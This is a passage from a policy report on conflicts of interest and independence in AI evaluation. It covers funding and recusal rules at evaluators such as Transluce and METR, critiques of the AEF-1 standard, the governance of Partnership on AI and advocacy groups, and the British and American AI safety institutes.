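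Together these gifts made up 38% of its revenue. A share this large would have been within METR's old limit on employee gifts but breaks its current ban. The letter's conditions do not rule out such gifts, because the gifts come from individuals, are not commercial business, and do not depend on findings.

The split between the two companies matters more than the total because a harsh report might anger donors who work at the company assessed. If it angered all of them, Transluce would risk losing 6% of its revenue over a report on OpenAI and 32% over one on Anthropic. In the OpenAI pilot, the larger share of donations comes from employees of a rival, Anthropic, so any influence from that money would favour a harsher report. People who give their own money to an AI evaluator probably want it to be honest about their employer, so the pressure may be small in both cases. But a reader told only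 that Transluce takes no money from AI companies would not know about these donations or the pressure they might create.

Transluce requires staff who carry out or oversee an evaluation to report potential conflicts of interest, then decides whether to recuse them or add more scrutiny of their work. Recusal is compulsory for anyone who works for the developer being evaluated or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant.

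Under Transluce's recusal rules, a researcher whose spouse has a large holding of OpenAI shares cannot work on an evaluation of OpenAI. If a researcher's brother has the same holding and the researcher reports it as a potential conflict, Transluce may recuse the researcher but does not have to. A researcher with a large holding of Anthropic shares must be recused from work on Anthropic's models. Recusal from work on OpenAI's models is not compulsory for that researcher, even though a damaging report on OpenAI could make them richer.

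Published results must also disclose whether Transluce has received funding from the developer, its immediate competitors, or employees of either. A report on the OpenAI pilot should therefore mention the Anthropic employees' donations. A "developer employee" is someone employed at the time of the gift, so the rule does not cover a donor who left Anthropic last month and kept all their shares. It does not cover investors either.

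The policy counts an organisation as part of an AI company if largely the same people govern both, and it names the OpenAI Foundation as an example. Transluce therefore could not accept a grant from the foundation and still tell readers that it had no revenue from AI developers.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Some evaluators had already been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. In November, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) extended the complaint to the whole AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

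Bak-Coleman points to personal ties as well as funding. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders. Rajiv Dattani is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid for the environmental inspectors.

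The comparison is effective because most people would distrust those inspectors, but a chart of connections does not show how strong each one is. In such a small field, almost anyone with ten years' experience will have worked for, or taken money from, someone else on the chart. METR is near the centre of the chart, yet it has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid. Bak-Coleman also borrows METR's test of whether a "reasonable person" who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. METR wrote that test for the conflicts of individual staff. If it is applied to the funding of a whole field, nearly every evaluator may fail it, and it gives no way to tell the better ones from the worse.

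People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. His December post, the stronger of the two, examines the standard rule by rule.

#### Past jobs and job offers

The checklist question on employment covers only people who work for the tested company or a competitor while evaluating it. It misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract last week, or has a pending job offer there. Disclosure rules elsewhere cover the past several years. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

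Bak-Coleman gives three cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. Someone who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

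Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that any of these people softened a finding. His source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. This is to METR's credit, but it supports his criticism of the standard, since a less careful evaluator could have answered "No" and said nothing more.

The job talks are the most serious of the three cases, because someone who hopes to join a company has an obvious reason to please it, while a former employee may feel either loyalty or resentment towards an old employer. Disclosure is not enough here, and recusal would have been better unless METR had nobody else who could do the work.

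AEF-1 could close most of this gap by adding two questions, one about work for the company or its rivals in the past four years and one about job discussions or offers. Evaluators could answer them with almost no effort. Bak-Coleman's examples are mostly reasons to require this kind of disclosure rather than to ban hiring from AI companies.

#### Competitors' stakes

Requirement 2.2 concerns control by the company under test. Bak-Coleman points out that it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator of Anthropic, or vice versa, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

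Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He says that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require disclosure if Anthropic still holds the stake. The letter goes further than AEF-1 because it says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It sets no threshold for ownership, so a small stake might not count.

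Goodfire may have a second conflict of interest, involving OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator whose owners might sell it to the company it assesses has more at stake than a researcher who hopes for a job there. The AEF-1 employment question would not reveal that stake.

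#### Donors' holdings

According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his fictional example, a brother and sister co-found an AI company, and the brother gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. The brother then assesses his sister's company, and she offers him a job during the assessment. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these ties.

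The example is far-fetched, and an honest evaluator would have to disclose much of it under the general wording of requirement 2.4. But the part about the father has real parallels. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and given large sums to AI safety. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. After such a transfer, the donor can no longer hope to profit personally, but the charity still has more to give away if the shares rise.

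Evaluators cannot easily check every donor's portfolio, but an evaluator could ask any donor who supplies more than, say, 10% of its income whether that donor holds a significant stake in an AI company, and publish the answer. This would treat large investors the same way Transluce already treats company employees.

#### The hope of future access

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. This is true of any standard that evaluators write for themselves, because the company decides whom it admits. In OpenAI's pilots, for example, Transluce and METR will be writing up their first findings while the next round is still open to negotiation. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and giving Transluce broader access. METR has a preliminary agreement for another study, subject to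 a deal on its scope.

Apollo complained publicly during its own pilot, so this hope does not keep everyone quiet. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging result, because OpenAI had agreed in advance that Apollo could describe the limits on its work. The letter's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding but does not expressly protect future access. A contract that guaranteed a second assessment regardless of the first one's findings would reduce the pressure, but OpenAI has not announced one for Transluce or METR.

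## Partnership on AI and the advocacy groups: who belongs and who pays

Evaluators depend on donors and on the companies that give them access. A membership body could depend on its members instead, if they could vote out its leaders. Partnership on AI, a San Francisco nonprofit with 142 member organisations, appears to give its members no such vote, and the best-known advocacy groups have no voting members. In 2025 and 2026, opponents of these advocacy groups began asking who funds them, and the groups responded by asking who funds their opponents.

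### Who runs Partnership on AI

Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI in September 2016 and funded its early years with multi-year grants. The partnership brings companies, charities and universities together to write guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media, AI agents and the effects of AI on workers.

Any organisation can apply to become a partner, but the board must approve each application. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies that join make an annual "charitable contribution", but the page doesn't list amounts. The Partnership treats this money as general support, so a company cannot use it to buy a report on a topic of its choice, though it can still stop paying if it dislikes a report.

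The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from other organisations. At first the six founding companies held all the company seats, but the Partnership announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that other companies could hold them too. Its *Our Team* page listed an 18-member board with nine company directors, from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC and the Ford Foundation. Three directors left in August 2025, and the Partnership replaced them without changing the balance. Executives from Microsoft and then Apple chaired the board until March 2026, when the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC.

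Equal numbers give each side a veto if the board decides by simple majority. The nine company directors could stop the Partnership from calling for a ban on an AI product, even if all nine directors from outside industry wanted one. The outside directors could block a company proposal in the same way, but a deadlock usually favours companies already selling the product. The Partnership says directors do not decide the findings of individual projects, which gives its staff some protection. Directors still approve its overall research strategy and decide who may join.

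Partners do not seem to elect the directors. American charities whose members can elect directors must explain this on their tax return, and Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, contains no such explanation. The return lists 17 of the 19 directors as independent. For tax purposes, this mainly means they receive no significant pay from the charity and do no significant business with it, so an executive of a company that funds the Partnership can qualify.

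Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). If total revenue was close to the $9 million of 2024, the companies gave a little under $5 million. That is a small sum for Microsoft or Amazon, but the Partnership would struggle to replace it. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* shows that it spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and that its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. It returned to surplus in 2024. Recent philanthropic grants include $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund (Partnership on AI, 2026), and $750,000 over about three years from the MacArthur Foundation.

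### Who the partners are

Companies make up roughly 18% of Partnership on AI's partners but hold half the board seats. Its *Annual Report 2025* names 141 partners, of which about 25 are companies. The rest are mostly charities, universities and professional associations, along with a few public bodies such as UNICEF. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are partners. Anthropic is not listed, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a director of the Partnership in 2017.

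About 14 of Partnership on AI's 141 partners, or 10%, are based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. These include Sony and South Korea's AI safety institute, so the share from the Global South is smaller. Partnership on AI reported 114 partners in 18 countries in an earlier announcement and more than 140 in 17 countries in October 2025, so its membership has grown without spreading to more countries. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria was the only one of the 18 directors from an institution outside Europe and North America, and none of the three people who joined the board in August 2025 came from such an institution.

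### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019 and left in October 2020. In its resignation letter, the group complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its member companies or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership agreeing to one.

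Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry's behaviour takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said members had already made some "incremental choices" because of its work, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also mentioned changes on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies involved. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful, and on facial recognition had chosen to inform the debate rather than take a side.

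This was a weak answer to the complaint about influence. Joining a contest requires very little of a company, and outsiders could not check the changes that Lyons left anonymous. The answer on facial recognition is easier to defend, because Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, campaigned against it. No joint position was likely to satisfy both groups. But the Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, so its silence on a product that two of its founders sold looks worse than it would if it had never taken sides.

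Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were also members in 2020 and are no longer listed as partners. They may have had different reasons for leaving. The ACLU has stayed, and one of its staff was one of the Partnership's 18 directors. In 2025 the Partnership set up the SAIGE Council, a group of outside researchers, partly to protect the independence of its work. The council's role is advisory, and Access Now had complained that companies could listen to advice and ignore it.

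### Advocacy groups and the people they speak for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not need to compromise with companies to keep them as members. Its main gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated tokens then worth about $665 million on paper. Even $300 million in cash, less than half that value, would cover spending of $30 million a year for ten years without further fundraising. The gift protects FLI from pressure by later donors, but it also means that few outsiders could force it to change course.

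FLI's board has drawn heavily on its founders, who include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. More than 30,000 people signed FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but signing gave them no vote on FLI's leaders or its next campaign. FLI cannot assume that people who signed the letter also support its other policies.

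PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies much more on ordinary supporters. Volunteers in national groups, including in Britain, France and Germany, organise protests and write to politicians. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own director. The international body is a Dutch foundation, a legal form that has no members, so volunteers have no automatic right to elect or dismiss its board. They have some informal power, because a protest group can do very little without volunteers.

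The Pro-Human AI Coalition makes the broadest claim to representation. Its slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition", and it describes itself as more than 50 organisations across four continents. It lists five co-founders, including Aguirre and the businessman Frank McCourt, founder of the technology group Project Liberty. Its steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. At least four of the five are North American. FLI, Mila and the Omidyar Network are also partners in Partnership on AI.

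The first eleven members on the coalition's alphabetical list include an Oxford University research group, AI Safety Asia and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative. At least six of the eleven are American, among them the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital. Two have nearly identical names, the American Security Foundation and the American Security Fund, so the total may count some closely related groups twice. The coalition may well have members on four continents, but a coalition of 50 could do so with 47 American members and one from each of three other continents.

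The table compares the four groups' accountability. Its last column is a judgement based on the other two.

| Group | Who can join | Who can remove the leaders | For whom it may claim to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Organisations that the board approves | The board | Itself, and partners that endorse a particular document |
| Future of Life Institute | Nobody, though the public can sign its letters | The board | Itself, and signatories on the text they signed |
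| PauseAI | Any volunteer | The foundation's board, or the national group's own leadership | Volunteers who want a halt to AI development |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Organisations, with no admission rule in its description of how it works | No rule in the same description | Member organisations, on positions they have agreed |

None of these advocacy groups has a mandate from "humanity". A group can be right about AI without one, but claiming to represent the public requires more support than claiming to have a good argument.

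### The attacks on advocates' funding

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked what he called "propaganda money" behind public hostility to AI. Fortune (2025) traced most of the money he meant to the effective altruism movement. Sacks was right that wealthy donors had paid for much of the movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts their spending on nonprofits at hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, but this does not show that the donors created the public's worries. Sacks also has his own interest, as the founder of Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

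OpenAI went further while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its restructuring, and subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws and had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a poorly reworded copy of what appears to be a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the groups' opposition raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating.

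OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, which had supported him in court. But its subpoena also asked for Encode's communications about its support for SB 53, a California AI safety bill with little obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. A small nonprofit may have to spend a good part of its budget on lawyers to answer such a subpoena. Even if OpenAI only wanted information, its subpoenas could discourage other groups from criticising it.

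Critics on the American right accused safety groups of inventing local support. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* describes groups based in Washington and San Francisco that commissioned polls and sent mass text messages in favour of state AI bills. They also ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, a name that could mislead voters in Tennessee. The article is good evidence that national organisations ran the campaigns, but it does not show that poll respondents were insincere.

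The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* similarly accuses Humans First, a populist campaign for AI regulation, of being a fake grassroots movement. But the newsletter concedes that the organisers "didn't build these views" and only "harvested them". If conservatives already distrusted AI companies, outside money may have amplified their distrust but did not create it.

The widest attack came in September 2026 from the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as online censorship. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that evaluators, donors and journalists reinforce one another, with evaluators producing alarming findings, donors paying journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear giving evaluators more power. It also says that people who once tried to police speech on social media are now moving into AI safety.

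The report's main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts, such as a seven-day delay. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation. The report also says that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the American government.

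Much of this is guilt by association. Advising on a grant programme is not the same as controlling what AI models may say, and a chief executive's views on immigration have no evident bearing on whether METR's tests are sound. The report is more convincing when it says that investors in AI companies, such as Tallinn, also fund the organisations that assess them. The Foundation for Freedom Online judges others by their backers, so it should make its own easy to find, but its funding is harder to trace because it collects donations through another organisation, the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service.

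### The counter-charge against industry-linked groups

Safety advocates reply that the industry funds its own campaigns and hides some of the donors. Their main target is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but must name its donors. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) highlights a WIRED investigation that found Build American AI used outside firms to place undisclosed advertisements with influencers on TikTok and Instagram.

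The Tech Oversight Project's headline blurs the difference between companies and the people who run them. The known donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who both gave as individuals. The Project is not a neutral source either, since it started with money from the Omidyar Network, which now helps steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition.

Another industry-friendly group, Innovation Council Action, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can campaign without naming its donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal political committees. It could still be paying for other kinds of advocacy, which it would not have to report until its annual tax filing.

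PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a covert campaign against the group by Acutus, a news site that the publication Model Republic investigated. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Acutus linked PauseAI to "anti-technology extremism" in articles that appear to be AI-written. One of the site's reporters seems not to exist. PauseAI says that the campaign "appears to lead to OpenAI". But Model Republic also found favourable coverage of drug companies, cryptocurrency, natural gas and several Republican Senate candidates. Acutus may therefore be selling coverage to many clients, and its hostility to PauseAI does not show who paid for it.

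The safety side has undisclosed donors too. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation and has ties to three political committees, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), a quarter of this came from Anthropic. Regulation could affect Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself, so its gift deserves the same suspicion as money from OpenAI's president. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future, the industry's main election group, names all its donors, while Public First Action does not.

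Both sides also pay online video creators. ControlAI, a British safety group, had just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. ControlAI talks openly about this strategy. The complaint about Build American AI is that its advertisements did not tell viewers who was paying, and viewers need that information whichever side the message supports.

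### Donors and AI journalism

Journalists who could investigate these claims may depend on the same donors. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would spend $10 million by the end of 2027, including on grants to newsrooms. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, is close to the AI safety movement. It bans gifts from AI companies and their staff, but this does not remove the influence of donors who fear an AI catastrophe.

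Suppose a newspaper uses a Tarbell grant to hire its only AI reporter for a year. The reporter may be free to write anything, but an editor who hopes for a second year of funding might prefer a story about dangerous models to one about waste at a safety charity. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action shows that a publication with such funding can still criticise its own side. Readers could judge the newspaper's coverage more easily if it named the grant beside each article the grant paid for, and if Tarbell published the full list of newsrooms it funds.

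## Government AI safety institutes and their international network

AI safety institutes are part of government and funded by taxpayers, so they need neither donors nor company fees. Voters can eventually remove the politicians in charge, which gives them more control than supporters have over most advocacy groups. But those politicians set an institute's budget, choose its leaders, and usually want their country's AI industry to grow.

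Suppose a public institute finds a serious flaw in a new model a week before the developer is due to announce a large data centre in the same country. A private evaluator might worry about losing access, while the institute's staff might get a call from a minister's office asking whether the report could wait until after the announcement.

Governments can also pass laws that force companies to hand over models for testing, but few have done so. The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements, so a company could stop cooperating with them, as it could with METR. Refusing a government institute would be riskier, though, because the government can regulate the company or stop buying its products.

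### Britain's AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*, a blog post by the AI audit firm BABL AI, interprets the 2025 name change as reflecting a sharper focus on national security.

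The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the American center's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million a year.

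In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included an extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The government therefore pays for AI testing while buying shares in the industry, although it invests in smaller British firms and the institute mostly studies the largest developers.

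The package also created a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic nominally worth up to £200 million. The conflict of interest is fairly small because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to evaluate the companies' models. A similar gift to the AI Security Institute, which does evaluate their models, would be much harder to defend.

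The AI Security Institute already works closely with the companies it examines. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, and the institute has since expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. It still publishes a good deal, including a recent paper in *Science* on how AI models persuade people and a comparison of models' hacking abilities. In that comparison, two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

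On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

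It is a good sign that officials can tell a prime minister this in public. But Burnham was making a similar argument that day, as part of his case for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, so the warning was useful to him. A better test of the institute's independence would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a dangerous flaw in a model they had just bought for hospitals.

### The 2023 complaints about conflicts of interest

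The institute's independence was in question before the 2023 summit. The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit that investigates technology and democracy, looked into the taskforce's members and called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

The strongest complaint concerned Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and helped represent the prime minister in preparing the summit. Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment company he had co-founded and in which DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in 2017 and 2022. A person on sabbatical normally expects to go back, so Clifford had a reason to keep these investors happy while planning a summit on how governments should handle companies like DeepMind.

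Paul Christiano, another member, worked at OpenAI until 2021. The Citizens asked the department whether he still had a financial interest in the company and got no reply. The answer mattered because the taskforce was about to get early access to OpenAI's models. The taskforce had also chosen Christiano's Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as a partner.

The other two complaints were weaker. Yoshua Bengio's research institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in grants that began between 2016 and 2022, but the money went to the university-linked institute rather than to him. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. *Byline Times* wrote that he had received it "personally", but such grants usually pay for an academic's research. They may be evidence that Krueger shared the funders' views, but they do not give him a stake in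 any AI company.

The government never answered these complaints individually. It had already said that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, and the department were responsible for identifying and dealing with any conflicts of interest he had. According to the taskforce's first progress report, all appointments would also follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government. When The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, the department did not respond. A public register of members' interests would have resolved the question about Christiano.

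### The American centre and the White House

President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Donald Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

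The new government changed the centre's direction but did not stop it from testing models. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with such agreements to five. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) explains that these cover tests before and after a model's release, and that companies may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions, which many private evaluators would like to have, let testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

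The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its access. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It is unusual for a company to lobby for the body that tests its products, but less surprising when the testing is voluntary and the results stay private. The government also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not released the text.

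In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that, by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

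A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Other supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. These arguments are reasonable, since a testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director is easy to ignore. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry.

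The critics have the better case for now. The White House has described its aim as "continued U.S. leadership" in AI, and a report that an American model is dangerous could hinder that. The centre's closeness to the president also doesn't explain why it hasn't published its results, because it could brief the White House and still release a public version. The public can't tell whether the missing results are the inconvenient ones, as with unpublished drug trials.

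On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra ability a model gives its user. The draft covers how to run tests, so it does not replace the missing reports on how particular models performed.

### Dropping "safety" from the name

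Both institutes and two related bodies have dropped "safety" from their names since early 2025. The table draws on BABL AI, ABC News, MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
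| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium |
| By October 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

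A new name alone is little evidence that an institute's work has changed. The British institute has survived a change of governing party, received more money, and still warns about losing control of AI. The American changes went further. The consortium of outside organisations that works with NIST is now meant to promote American AI technology as well as measure AI. An official body has a conflict of interest when it tests a product it also promotes.

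An institute would be harder to redirect if its director had a fixed term and the law required it to publish its results, but a new government could still cut its budget.

### What the international network does

The international network dates from November 2024, and the AI Security Institute (2026) still lists only the ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore. The network took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, with people from industry and civil society.

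The network mostly decides on methods. It has produced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests of AI, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The list helps institutes compare results, but it does not give them access to models or oblige companies to do anything.

Members have also tested models together. For the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya supplied test data in Kiswahili, which was useful because a model that refuses to help with fraud in English may not refuse in Kiswahili.

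### Why so few countries belong

The network began as a group of governments that already had an institute or a similar office. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* describes the members as agencies set up after the 2023 summit. Few governments had created such an agency within a year of the summit, and those that had were mostly rich. All ten members are allies or close partners of the United States, which probably made it easier to discuss sensitive tests.

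The network's membership has stayed the same even though Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded institutes, so timing cannot explain why none of them has its own seat. Germany is represented through the EU, which is a member alongside France. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

Sources disagree on how many of the network's members come from the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count two out of eleven, Kenya and Singapore, though the network's own list has ten members. They include Singapore because their definition of the Global South covers all of Southeast Asia. Singapore belongs to the G77, the main group of developing countries at the United Nations, but it is richer per person than Britain.

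Kenya is the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes, if "Global South" means Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. Counting Singapore would double the Global South's share of the network from 10% to 20% without giving any poor country more say. Singapore helps to lead joint tests and has little in common with a government that cannot afford the computing power to run them.

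### What a newer institute can and cannot copy

To help governments that want to found an institute learn from existing ones, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi compared eleven jurisdictions in *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*. The study covered eight of the network's ten members (all but Australia and South Korea), plus India, Brazil and China, and examined each institute's governance, aims and activities. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, paid for the work. According to the foundation's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, the jurisdictions were chosen to include the major ones from every region.

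The Centre for Communication Governance concluded that newer institutes may not be able to copy the older ones fully. They have less money, and their countries have less say in international work on AI safety, which makes useful partnerships harder to find. The Centre also noted that they face different risks, including bias and low digital literacy, and warned that the worldwide shift from safety towards innovation could do particular harm where such problems persist.

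Suppose a country wants to set up an institute with a budget of $2 million a year. It could easily make the institute part of a ministry, as Britain did. The institute could also use published test methods to check whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a local language, since anyone can test a model already on sale. But it could not easily persuade an American company to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The company would have little to lose by refusing, because the country is a small market and has no other leverage over it. The proposed African institute might have more bargaining power if it represented many countries.

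Funding is a problem even within the network. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each. Britain's budget is about $80 million, so either the average excludes Britain or budgets elsewhere are much smaller.

The study recommends that new institutes include groups from outside government in their governance, seek more representation in international work, and use their limited resources strategically. The first recommendation is probably the most useful, because outside board members could object publicly if a minister tried to suppress a report. Institutes that copied the British or American structure would remain vulnerable to such suppression.

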